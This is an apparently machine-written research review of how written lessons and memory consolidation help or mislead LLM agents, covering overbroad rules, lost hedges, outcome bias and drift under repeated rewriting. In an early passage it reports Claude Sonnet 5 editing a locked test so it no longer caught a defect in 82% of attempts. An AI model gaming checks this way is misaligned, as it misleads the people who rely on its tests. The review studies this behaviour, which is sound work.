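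Other tests show a clearer benefit from written lessons. *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (Shen, Zha and colleagues, 2026) compared lessons with the raw experience behind them. Lessons gave better results in a simulated online shop and on real software bugs, while raw experience was slightly better for mathematics. Both were much better than no memory. The researchers say the lessons filter out the noise in agents' trajectories.

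That filtering can cause mistakes in boundary cases. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, agents completed ten coding tasks in which the program was correct and locked but its test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. They then faced 50 cases in which the locked program was broken and the test was correct. Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the defect in 82% of attempts when given its own notes, 0.8% when given the raw transcripts and 3% without memory. Raw transcripts don't always help, though, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 they raised the rate from 11% to 45%.

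### The causes of 355 failures

To find out how memory leads to failure, Lee and colleagues looked at tasks that the agent solved in all three runs without memory but failed with it. There were 355 such failures across the three existing methods and two versions of their own method, one of which lets the agent consult the episode behind a lesson. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful one, found the first turn where they diverged in a way that led to the failure, and judged the cause.

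| Cause | Meaning | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | The lesson was false, or did harm in the very tasks it claimed to cover | 70 |
| Out-of-scope item | The lesson was sound, but its stated or implied scope did not include the task | 41 |
| Misused item | The lesson was sound and relevant, but the agent misread or stretched it | 45 |
| Missed better item | The agent followed a sound lesson when memory held a more suitable one | 28 |
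| No link to memory | No lesson explained the divergence | 171 |

The agent had followed a lesson in 184 of the failures, or 52%. The table has no separate row for overbroad lessons. An overbroad lesson belongs with the wrong items if its wording plainly covered the failed task, but it may count as out of scope if it had an unstated but implied limit. The judge therefore attributed at most 111 failures (31%) to overbroad lessons, and that count includes some lessons that were false rather than overbroad.

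These counts depend on what one model, the judge, could infer from the transcripts. The judge could link a failure to a lesson only if the agent's reasoning referred to the lesson or its actions followed the lesson's steps, so it would miss less visible influences. It could also link a failure to a lesson the agent had followed when the failure had another cause. Rerunning the same task without that one lesson would be a better test, and is closer to what Tang and colleagues did.

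The clearest example of a wrong rule comes from ALFWorld, the household tasks that Shinn and colleagues used for Reflexion. To examine an object under a lamp, the agent has to hold the object while the lamp is on. ExpeL's rule was that the task is complete once the lamp is on and the object is beside it, "either on the surface or in your hand". An agent looking for a vase found it on the desk, switched on the lamp next to it, declared the task complete and failed.

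One of the successful episodes behind this rule contradicts it. The lamp was on from turn 4 with a pencil beside it, but the task ended only at turn 8, when the agent picked up the pencil. This is evidence that the agent had to hold the object. The model read a batch that included this episode, then added the words about the surface, which explicitly made holding the object optional.

Some failures were much milder. In one, a user's friend, Ronald, had texted to ask the user to order some items from Amazon and send him a payment request, and the user asked the agent to do it. The agent did both, then texted Ronald to confirm, because it was following a ReasoningBank lesson about contacts who ask for information, and the lesson's last step was to send a reply. The benchmark allowed no changes to the phone's messages, so the attempt failed. The judge called the lesson out of scope, but a real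 person would probably not have minded the extra text.

In one case, a lesson correctly stated that the items on a customer's pending order could be changed only once. The agent concluded that it could change other details, such as the address, any number of times. The lesson did not imply this, and the agent failed because it changed the address a second time.

The causes also varied with the kind of lesson. With Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines from successful episodes, 2 of 68 failures came from a wrong item and 11 from an item out of scope. With ExpeL's free-form rules, 31 of 101 failures came from a wrong item and 5 from one out of scope. ExpeL may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers left out the retries that normally let it compare failed and successful attempts at the same task.

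*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents sometimes failed when they reused memories from other kinds of programming work. Some relied on memories that only looked relevant, and others applied good practices where the task called for something else. Memories about checking one's work also gave some agents false confidence, so they ran superficial checks, accepted the results and missed task requirements.

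## How weak evidence becomes a firm rule

A lesson can be right about where it applies and still make an agent more confident than the evidence justifies. The fuller cache lesson states the correct conditions, but it is based on a single episode. If the writer leaves out "This worked once", an agent reading the lesson can't tell whether it came from one episode or 200.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It assumes that every success rate is equally likely before any evidence comes in. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is then

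$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

One success in one attempt gives an estimated success rate of 67%, and 200 in 200 gives 99.5%. Suppose the agent knows another way to free space that has worked 9 times out of 10, which gives an estimate of 83%. It should prefer that method to a lesson based on one success, but not to a lesson based on 200.

Too much certainty can also stop an agent from finding out that it is wrong. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of a stored note that a call to an online service failed. An agent that reads the note is less likely to try the service again, so it may never learn that the fault was temporary.

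A claim's certainty and scope can change separately. *EAIR* (2026) tracked business information as AI agents passed it along a chain of summaries. The first summary dropped the manager's hedge in 137 of 146 cases, while drift in scope stayed at or below 3.3% at every step. In one chain, the third and fourth handoffs still recorded that a step needed approval, but the final email said that approval had been given. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which grades medical claims against the quotations behind them, lists inflated strength, such as changing "may consider" to "should", and inflated scope as separate faults.

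### Hedges lost in rewriting

Most measurements of lost hedges come from rewritten scientific and medical texts, not from agents' lessons. They are still relevant because a model writing a lesson also restates a longer text in its own words.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to rewrite single sentences. In one example, a radiology report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for something on a chest X-ray, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. If *c*(*x*) is the certainty that a text *x* expresses, the change from a source *x*ₒ to its rewritten version *x*ₘ is

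$$\delta = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

Certainty distortion is the share of rewritten sentences for which δ is not zero. To detect a change, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 mini the two texts as A and B, asked which one expressed its main finding with more certainty, then swapped the order and asked again. If the model picked a different text each time, they counted the pair as a tie.

The 129 people who made such comparisons on 240 pairs agreed only weakly with each other, but the model matched their average opinion better than the typical person did. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the verdict on any one sentence.

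The sources were 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The table shows certainty distortion in percent.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as a news report | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
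| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often with the scientific findings, and Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it in radiology. Human-written news versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals in only 23.9% of cases, which suggests that journalistic style alone doesn't explain why the models' news reports became firmer. This comparison is loose because the journalists had other aims and more context.

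Hedged sentences have more room to become firmer than confident ones do, which alone could skew the results toward greater certainty. Belem and colleagues therefore compared equal numbers of the least and most certain sentences. Among the scientific findings, four of the five models raised certainty in 50–75% of the least certain sentences and lowered it in 20–50% of the most certain. Shorter outputs did not fully explain the effect either.

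The researchers then had each model keep paraphrasing its own output, for five rounds in total. Most of the change in the scientific findings came in the first round, but in radiology it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty hardly changed. This matters for any memory system that merges its lessons, because each merge rewrites them again.

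Instructions only partly helped. Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original degree of certainty. With all three instructions, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news reports. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases roughly equal, but about two in five sentences still changed.

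### Medical notes and scientific abstracts

*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) looks for specific expressions instead of comparing whole sentences. Its benchmark has 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 pairs of a medical condition and its qualifier, such as "pneumonia" and "possible". Three models either summarized each document for another clinician or rewrote it for the patient. With plain instructions, the models often left the condition out. When they mentioned it, they kept the original level of certainty in only 34–46% of cases. They removed the qualifier in 38–45%, which left a definite statement, and added doubt in about 2%.

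These figures are less exact than they look. Just over a third of the benchmark's pairs are clear denials such as "no pneumonia", so the scores do not measure hedges alone. Du and colleagues also extracted the pairs with hand-written rules, which two reviewers judged correct 82% of the time.

An explicit instruction to keep uncertain statements uncertain raised the best result to about 63%. Misunderstanding can't fully explain why hedges were lost. When the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Flash one short passage at a time and asked how certain the passage was, the model chose the right level out of five in 78% of cases, so it recognized hedges more often than it kept them.

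Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, mainly measured the breadth of claims. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three changes: from a stated group to a whole category, from past to present tense, and from a description to a recommendation. In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as effective and safe for such patients but omitted the dose, the period and the comparison.

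Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, made claims broader in 26–73% of cases. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in summaries by human experts. Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds, although the Claude models stayed close to the originals throughout. According to Peters and Chin-Yee, the broader claims often kept words such as "suggests" and "may". So a summary can drop the limits on a claim's scope while keeping its hedge, the reverse of what happened in *EAIR*. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated sweeping statements as more credible than scientists and laypeople did, which may be why models broaden claims.

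Newer models have replaced all ten that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, and later results are mixed. Belem and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with larger models from 2026. In news reports, Claude Opus 4.7 distorted certainty in 55.7% of cases, fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. GPT-5.4 distorted it in 46.1%, about the same as its smallest version, but lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. In radiology, GPT-5.4 still mostly raised certainty.

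*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) describes a similar caution in newer GPT models, including GPT-6 Astra, which soften or withdraw claims when they revise a text. The models softened overstated claims at least twice as often as well-supported ones, but about a third of the claims that GPT-6 Astra withdrew had good support. A lesson written by such a model might therefore make strong evidence look weak.

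### Plans and rumours stored as facts

Tests of memory systems are more relevant to agents' lessons, although most of these tests involve facts about people. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that commercial memory software rewrites casual, hedged remarks as statements of fact, even when nobody is trying to deceive it. An instruction to preserve the speaker's hedges reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

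Memory systems can also record plans as facts. A user who is thinking of moving to Seattle may appear in memory as someone who lives there. In *AgentMemGate*, Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari (2026) tested two memory products, Mem0 and Graphiti, both running on GPT-5.5, on 147 conversations in which users later carried out a plan, dropped it or left it open. Before the outcome was known, Mem0 presented 35.2% of the plans that never came true as already accomplished, and Graphiti 27.3%. Mem0 still answered 78.9% of the questions at the end of the conversations correctly, because later messages had often made the outcome clear. A test of final answers alone would therefore miss most of these errors.

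How much weight a statement deserves also depends on its source. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) pairs histories in which a user states something with histories in which the same statement comes from elsewhere, such as a third party's report, and the user never confirms it. The study tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the system stored at least some unconfirmed statements as if they had more authority than their source allowed. In the remaining combination, it stored none of the unconfirmed statements.

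An instruction worked much better here than in the rewriting experiments. When the researchers required the models to store each statement, 55.8% of the unconfirmed statements gained authority. When they also asked for the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement by the user, the figure fell to 9.9%, and the models kept almost as many statements as before. This may be because a model can copy the name of a source but has to find new words for a degree of certainty.

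### One unlucky run

A model can preserve a hedge only if the record contains one. The record of an episode often ends in just success or failure and may contain no sign that the result was due to chance, so the model writing the lesson has to infer that.

People tend to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described this habit, called outcome bias, in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). If one tool succeeds 84% of the time and another 60%, choosing the first is right even when it fails. An agent that uses it will still see about one failure in every six runs, and a system such as ReasoningBank will prompt for a lesson about preventing each one.

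Nakayashiki tested whether bad luck affects the next decision through such lessons. The experiment used 256 invented worlds, each with a recurring task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. A log recorded the results of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its runs and the worse one in 50–70%, and they cost the same. In one sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240.

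Each world had four scripted versions of the previous run, in which an agent used either the better or the worse tool and either succeeded or met a temporary error. Nakayashiki assigned the outcomes, so they gave no information about which choice was wise. A model read one version and wrote a lesson using ReasoningBank's released instructions, slightly changed to fit these tasks and let the lesson name the tools. A fresh session of the same model, the reader, then received the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first in the next run. The memory item was the lesson from that run, a lesson from the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool.

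Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. After the better tool failed by chance, readers given the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% both for readers given the irrelevant fact and for readers given the lesson from a success. All readers had the same log and knew about the same failure.

Nakayashiki's main measure also allows for any effect of the failure itself. Let *Y* be the share of readers who choose the worse tool, with *f* for a failure in the previous run and *s* for a success:

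$$(Y_{f,\,\text{lesson}} - Y_{s,\,\text{lesson}}) - (Y_{f,\,\text{irrelevant}} - Y_{s,\,\text{irrelevant}})$$

With the observed rates, this measure is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 12.6. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before the main run, so the run's results could not have influenced the choice of measure.

The lesson led readers to choose the worse tool only when the prompt also reported that the better tool's previous run had failed. When the prompt reported that the run had succeeded, readers with the same lesson chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. The experiment did not include a memory item that repeated the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect might come from reading about the failure twice.

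### When a failure is a good reason to switch

In half the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. Switching tools after another failure is then clearly a mistake. In the sample world, that failure lowers the better tool's record from 84.2% to 83.8%, and it would take 95 failures in a row to bring it below the other tool's. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in the worlds with this statement and 18.1 points in the worlds where the log contained only the totals.

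So most of the effect arose where switching is easier to defend. If nobody has said failures are independent, a recent failure may be a sign that something is broken. Suppose a third of the better tool's failures come from faults that also ruin the next run, and its overall success rate is still 84%. Right after a failure, its chance of success is about 59%, slightly below the other tool's 60%. Such faults would show up as clusters of failures in a full log, but not in totals.

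There were reasons to doubt this explanation even in those worlds. According to the prompt, both tools were working that day and the log had been stable for months. Readers given the irrelevant fact had the same grounds for suspecting a fault and almost never switched. The lesson accounted for the difference, although its writer had seen nothing the reader didn't already know.

The reader could not be sure of that. The prompt described the memory only as coming from earlier runs of the task, so a reader could reasonably assume the lesson was based on longer experience. A lesson labeled as coming from one failed run would not have given the reader this reason to trust it over the log, though Nakayashiki did not test such a lesson.

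A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect. Readers with the resulting lesson chose that tool 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for readers with the irrelevant fact. The main measure was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. This may be because the log clearly contradicted any advice to use the worse tool, or because ReasoningBank's instruction for failures is written on the assumption that something should change. The scripts also differed, since the agent gave a reason only when it chose the better tool.

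The result does not show that lucky successes are harmless for agents in general, because these readers had a reliable count of hundreds of runs for each tool, which agents often lack. Nakayashiki did not test readers without the log, who might have been easier to mislead in either direction.

### Lessons that moved their readers

In some lessons, the model turned a single error into a general principle. In one world, the better tool had succeeded in 155 of 180 runs and the worse in 119 of 180, and according to the log, failures were independent. After one failure, Grok 4.7 wrote, "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check." The reader of that lesson chose the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5 called a similar failure "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised staying with the more reliable tool.

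In another example, Qwen 3.8 Max sensibly advised trying the other tool in the same run if a backup tool fails and the task allows another action. Its reader applied this advice to the first choice of the next run, before anything had failed. This is closer to a misused lesson than to an overconfident one. Nakayashiki did not measure how often each occurred.

The average hides large differences between models. The table shows the percentage of the time that readers chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. The last two columns are for lessons written under changed instructions.

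| Model | Lesson, ReasoningBank's instructions | Irrelevant fact | Lesson, with a note on judging decisions | Lesson, same instruction for success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 4.3 | 33.1 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 3.1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
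| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 3.1 |

Each model read its own lessons, so we can't tell from the table whether the stronger models wrote better lessons or read them more critically. Kimi K3 never obeyed the bare order to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in only 4 of 1,024 answers, yet lessons misled both of them in more than a tenth of cases. A lesson comes with reasons, which may make it more persuasive than an order.

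### Two changes to the instructions

The first change targeted outcome bias directly by adding three sentences to ReasoningBank's instructions. These told the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, that one outcome is not enough to settle this, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The change reduced the average rate from 11.6% to 7.5% and eliminated the problem for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but made no clear difference for Qwen 3.8 Max, Mistral Large 4 or Kimi K3.

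The second change replaced the separate instructions for success and failure with a single instruction for both. It also told the writer to say so if nothing about the task needed to change. The average fell to 3.1%, and five of the six most affected models clearly improved. Mistral Large 4 was again the exception. Because this version changed two things at once, the experiment can't show which contributed more to the drop.

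The test of both remedies was easy in one respect, because every failure was temporary and it was always right to keep using the better tool. A writer that has learned to discount single failures might also discount the first sign that a tool has really broken. Nakayashiki did not include such cases, so we don't know how much harm either remedy could do in them.

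## What repeated rewriting does to lessons

Each lesson in Nakayashiki's experiment came directly from one episode and was never revised. Many systems use consolidation, in which a model keeps rewriting its stored lessons, so a lesson may be rewritten dozens of times after the episode it came from.

If *e* is an episode and *p* the model's probability distribution over texts, a lesson written once is a draw from *p*(lesson | *e*). A consolidated memory *m* is a draw that also depends on the previous version:

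$$m_k \sim p(m \mid m_{k-1}, e_k)$$

When an agent rewrites a lesson, earlier episodes affect the new version only through the old one. If the old version has lost a condition, it can return only when a new episode shows it again or the model supplies it from its training.

Small losses add up. Suppose each rewrite of the fuller cache lesson has a 98% chance of keeping the words about the backup. The chance that they survive 50 independent rewrites is

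$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.364$$

So the condition would disappear in nearly two cases out of three, even though each rewrite looks almost perfect. Designers consolidate lessons anyway because it saves space and a second episode can improve a lesson, for example by revealing an exception.

### Contexts that collapse

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that repeated revision loses information. The first is brevity bias, the tendency of automatic methods for improving prompts to converge on short, generic instructions. In earlier research on generating software tests, such methods kept producing nearly the same instruction, "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which gives a programmer almost no information.

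Context collapse is more sudden. It can happen when a model rewrites all its notes at every step. In one example, an agent working on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, used a system called Dynamic Cheatsheet to keep its strategies in one growing document. After 60 steps, the document had 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any notes.

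This single case can't show how often such collapses happen, but *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reports a similar one in ALFWorld, the household simulation. In one rewrite, a model merged 50 lessons totaling about 48,500 characters into a single lesson of 1,960 characters. An agent running on Qwen3.5-27B solved 37 of 48 tasks with the 50 lessons, 24 with the merged lesson, and 19 without memory.

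### Adding and editing small entries

Zhang and colleagues' system, ACE, stores lessons as separate entries instead of rewriting the whole document. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. After a task, one model draws lessons from the attempt, and another turns them into a few new entries or corrections. Ordinary code then merges these into the store and removes near-duplicates. Unedited entries keep their exact wording, including their conditions, and no single bad rewrite can erase everything.

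On the AppWorld test, an agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without notes, 51.9% when it built notes during the test with Dynamic Cheatsheet, and 56.1% when it did so with ACE. With ACE, the agent reached 59.5% when it first practised on training tasks. The two systems differ in more than how they edit notes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of ACE's higher score came from keeping entries separate.

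ACE also has drawbacks. Its agent read about twice as much text per AppWorld task as an agent without notes, although providers charge less for text that they have already processed. When the agent labeled financial documents without being shown the right answers, ACE lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that detailed notes are unnecessary for some tasks, such as a number game that a single rule can solve.

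Small entries don't prevent all decline either. *Useful Memories* reports later tests in which ACE's accuracy on AppWorld ended 10 points below its peak with Claude Sonnet 5 and 50 points below it with GPT-5.4 mini. Some of ACE's entries were also too narrow. One entry for household tasks that involve heating an object was to put the hot mug in the cabinet, although such tasks have many other destinations.

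### Nineteen puzzles the agent had already solved

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* supplied correct solutions, so that mistakes in the agent's episodes could not explain any decline in its memory. The tasks were generated puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver must work out how one coloured grid turns into another. Each puzzle combined one of six rules for selecting objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven changes, such as recolouring them. The agent had to write a program that made the change.

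The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They showed the model one puzzle at a time with its correct program, and the model updated its lessons after each. After ten rounds, the agent solved only 10 of the 19. When the model wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, the agent solved 18.

Published accounts of this result conflict. The paper's abstract gives 54% as GPT-5.4's failure rate on the puzzles, a later passage gives it as the accuracy, and the project page contains both versions. The paper's count resolves the conflict, since the agent solved 10 of 19 puzzles (52.6%) and failed on the other 9 (47.4%).

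The effect was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. Accuracy averaged 55.8% with one puzzle at a time and 70.0% with all of them at once, a gap of 14 points instead of 42. The puzzles were also ones the model had just solved, which exaggerates any later drop because the model wouldn't solve all of them every time.

A larger test avoids most of this problem. It used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten, so most of the loss came after the first round.

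The lessons from the first round seem to have made the agent more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others, which that average doesn't show. After that round, the agent failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. For a puzzle it solves half the time, the chance of failing all ten runs is only about 1 in 1,000. Since its overall average was 55.1%, it must have solved the other 22 puzzles about 83% of the time.

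Some of the harm came from the agent trusting the lessons too much. With the same kind of memory, an automatic search for a better prompt raised accuracy after ten rounds from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best prompt it found had the agent treat any strategy "only as a tentative hint, not a correct rule".

### A rise and then a fall

Consolidation often helps at first. In ScienceWorld, the simulation of school science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates of four episodes each, then declined until the hundredth update, sometimes falling below the score without memory. On WebShop, the simulated store, Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.64 after 8 examples but 0.20 after 128, the same as without memory.

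The decline also appeared when newer models had full control over their notes. On the grid puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Each peak is the best of several measurements on 50 puzzles, so luck accounts for part of the fall from it, but DeepSeek V4 Pro also ended below its score without memory. Longer prompts don't explain the decline, since padding them to about 790,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 3.6 points.

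The WebShop experiments also show how much damage one lesson can do. One workflow was to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, but it didn't define "suitable". When the researchers deleted this workflow and kept the other seven, GPT-5.4 mini's perfect purchases rose from 7 to 14 in 50 attempts, and its clicks to the next page fell from 421 to 181. GPT-5 mini's perfect purchases rose from 18 to 23. Each result comes from a single run. The memory came from only one pass through the training examples, so a lesson can lack an important condition early in the rewriting process.

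In ALFWorld, the researchers gave the model the same episodes on three schedules. The lessons were best when the model handled each type of task separately, worse when it handled all the episodes in one pass, and worst when it updated the lessons batch by batch, which is how an agent in regular use would have to learn. Batch-by-batch updating scored 17 to 38 points lower than a single pass, and it went wrong faster when each batch mixed several types of task.

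### Misgrouping, interference and overfitting

The paper identifies three mechanisms behind these declines. One is misgrouping, in which the model merges episodes that need different methods. GPT-5.4 added two instructions to a lesson about keeping the objects inside a frame, first to search for a matching shape outside the frame, and then to mark the inner object with the outer one's colour. None of the puzzles required this combination. The model could tell the puzzle types apart when it was free to keep whole episodes, but its collection covered all six types only after 568 examples.

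Interference occurs when a lesson from one type of task misleads the agent in another, usually because the lesson has lost its conditions. For example, the ScienceWorld lesson about lighters and ovens doesn't exclude freezing tasks. After the first round of one ScienceWorld run, a lesson about boiling and burning mentioned a lighter only for when the stove is broken. The lesson about lighters and ovens lacks this condition too, although it may not be a rewrite of the boiling and burning lesson. Conditions don't always disappear, however. After 20 rounds, the memory in that run still contained the words "when the stove is broken".

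The loss was clearer in ALFWorld. After 200 rewrites, 21 of the 38 lessons began with an instruction to always light the target with the desk lamp, which only one of the six task types requires. The advice about cooling and cleaning objects was gone. With this memory, Qwen3.5-27B solved 22 of 48 tasks, down from 41 at the start. GPT-5.4 had written the original lessons, but the much weaker GPT-5 nano rewrote them, so a stronger model might have done less damage.

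Another experiment compared two memories over a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks. One contained lessons from the current task only, while the other merged lessons from every task so far. The merged memory finished 203 points behind and collected overgeneralized lessons about five times as fast, based on a model's labels. But lessons from the current task have an advantage anyway, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting.

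Overfitting means the memory becomes too closely tied to the examples it was built from. When the model repeatedly consolidated puzzles of one type, the agent still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

The project page's example of overfitting fits that description poorly, because the wording became vaguer rather than narrower. GPT-5 mini rewrote a lesson about a single puzzle, "recolor the largest object", 50 times. The first version gave "max size" as an example of what to look for. By the last version, the instruction was to find "the maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute". The lesson is still true, but it lost a detail rather than a condition, and the agent now has to work out that the attribute is size.

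### Forced, optional and no abstraction

One experiment tested whether the model should decide for itself when to write a lesson, using a stream of 400 puzzles with correct solutions. The forced policy required the model to turn every batch into lessons and discard the episodes. The optional policy let it write lessons, keep episodes, or delete them. The episodes-only policy let it keep or delete episodes but never write lessons.

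In the original runs, the optional policy generally beat the forced one, and episodes alone did at least as well as the optional policy. When the agent could read only the lessons from the optional memory, it did no better than it did with no memory.

Ten repeated runs gave a less tidy result. The table shows accuracy with GPT-5.4 after 400 puzzles, in percent.

| Puzzles per update | Forced lessons | Optional lessons |
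|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2 | 49.0 |
| 8 | 47.8 | 39.8 |
| 32 | 59.0 | 55.4 |

Letting the model choose did not reliably help, but access to all the original solutions raised the agent's score from 38.6% without memory to 76.6%. These puzzles are unusually favourable to stored solutions, though, because six selection rules and seven changes give only 42 combinations, and an old program often contains most of what a new puzzle needs.

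Results on other benchmarks vary. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini solved 91% of tasks with records of past episodes, 75% with ACE, 69% with Agent Workflow Memory and 52% without memory. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with ACE (74%) than with records of past episodes (66%) or without memory (68%).

The records in these two comparisons were summaries, not raw transcripts. A model wrote one summary of each episode, which the system never revised. The good result in ALFWorld is therefore evidence that text written once works better than text a model keeps rewriting, not only that transcripts work better than text.

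### Do lessons drift towards what the model expects?

The project page for *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* proposes a single explanation for the decline. A model generates each new version from the last, so its general pattern for a good lesson influences every rewrite. Unusual details are the most likely to drop out because they are the hardest to predict from the surrounding text. After enough rewrites, the memory reflects the model's general pattern more than the episodes it came from.

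The "largest object" lesson fits this account, and so does the history of one ExpeL rule. It began with 28 votes as specific advice for tasks in which the agent must examine one object with another. After 200 rounds, it had 99 votes and had become advice to prioritize actions that advance the current subgoal. That applies to any task, so it doesn't help the agent choose between actions. Because rewrites count as votes, the vague rule kept the votes the specific one had earned and gained more through rewriting. Like the radiology sentences that grew more certain with each paraphrase, the rule looked better supported as it moved further from its source.

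The researchers tested the idea more directly by restricting what the model could see or change at each update. The table shows accuracy after 400 puzzles, with one puzzle per update.

| What the model could do | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
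| Keep every solution and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Hiding old lessons while new ones were written added 20 points, which fits the idea that old lessons pull new ones towards a standard form. The paper calls rewriting lessons in place the most damaging step, but forbidding it added only about 7 points, which could be chance with 50 test puzzles. Even the best of these lessons did worse than the solutions, so some information was probably lost when the lessons were first written.

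With eight puzzles per update, however, hiding the old lessons did not help. After 200 puzzles, accuracy was 56% with them hidden and 58% with them visible. The researchers suggest that old lessons do less harm when updates are less frequent, and that they help the model place new material. This is plausible, but it means the explanation could fit either result.

Drift doesn't explain the success of grouped batches as easily. On both of the better ALFWorld schedules, the model wrote its lessons directly from the episodes instead of from earlier lessons. Grouping by task type took six passes instead of one but gave better lessons, probably because the model no longer had to sort the episodes itself. Drift also doesn't explain why mixed batches do more harm than uniform ones over the same number of updates.

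Repeated rewriting does not always damage lessons. On the 19 puzzles, the agent stayed at or near a perfect score even after 50 rounds in which the model saw all the solutions together. Having the sources in view seems to limit any drift.

Some memories also became too specific. One run with the 19 puzzles produced a single detailed lesson about finding a frame and hollowing out the objects inside it. GPT-5.4 applied this lesson to a new puzzle that only required removing one colour, and it failed all ten test grids, though it had passed all ten without memory.

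That result looks more like overwriting, the explanation that Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, give for several kinds of agent that modify themselves. They argue that an update made for new tasks can damage whatever supported the old ones. For a small update, the increase in errors on old tasks is approximately

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

Here *g* is the direction of change that improves performance on the new tasks, η is the size of the step, and *H* measures how sensitive the old tasks are to change in each direction. An update harms performance on the old tasks when it alters something they depend on. The formula assumes small, smooth changes, like those made to a model's weights, so it is only an analogy for written lessons.

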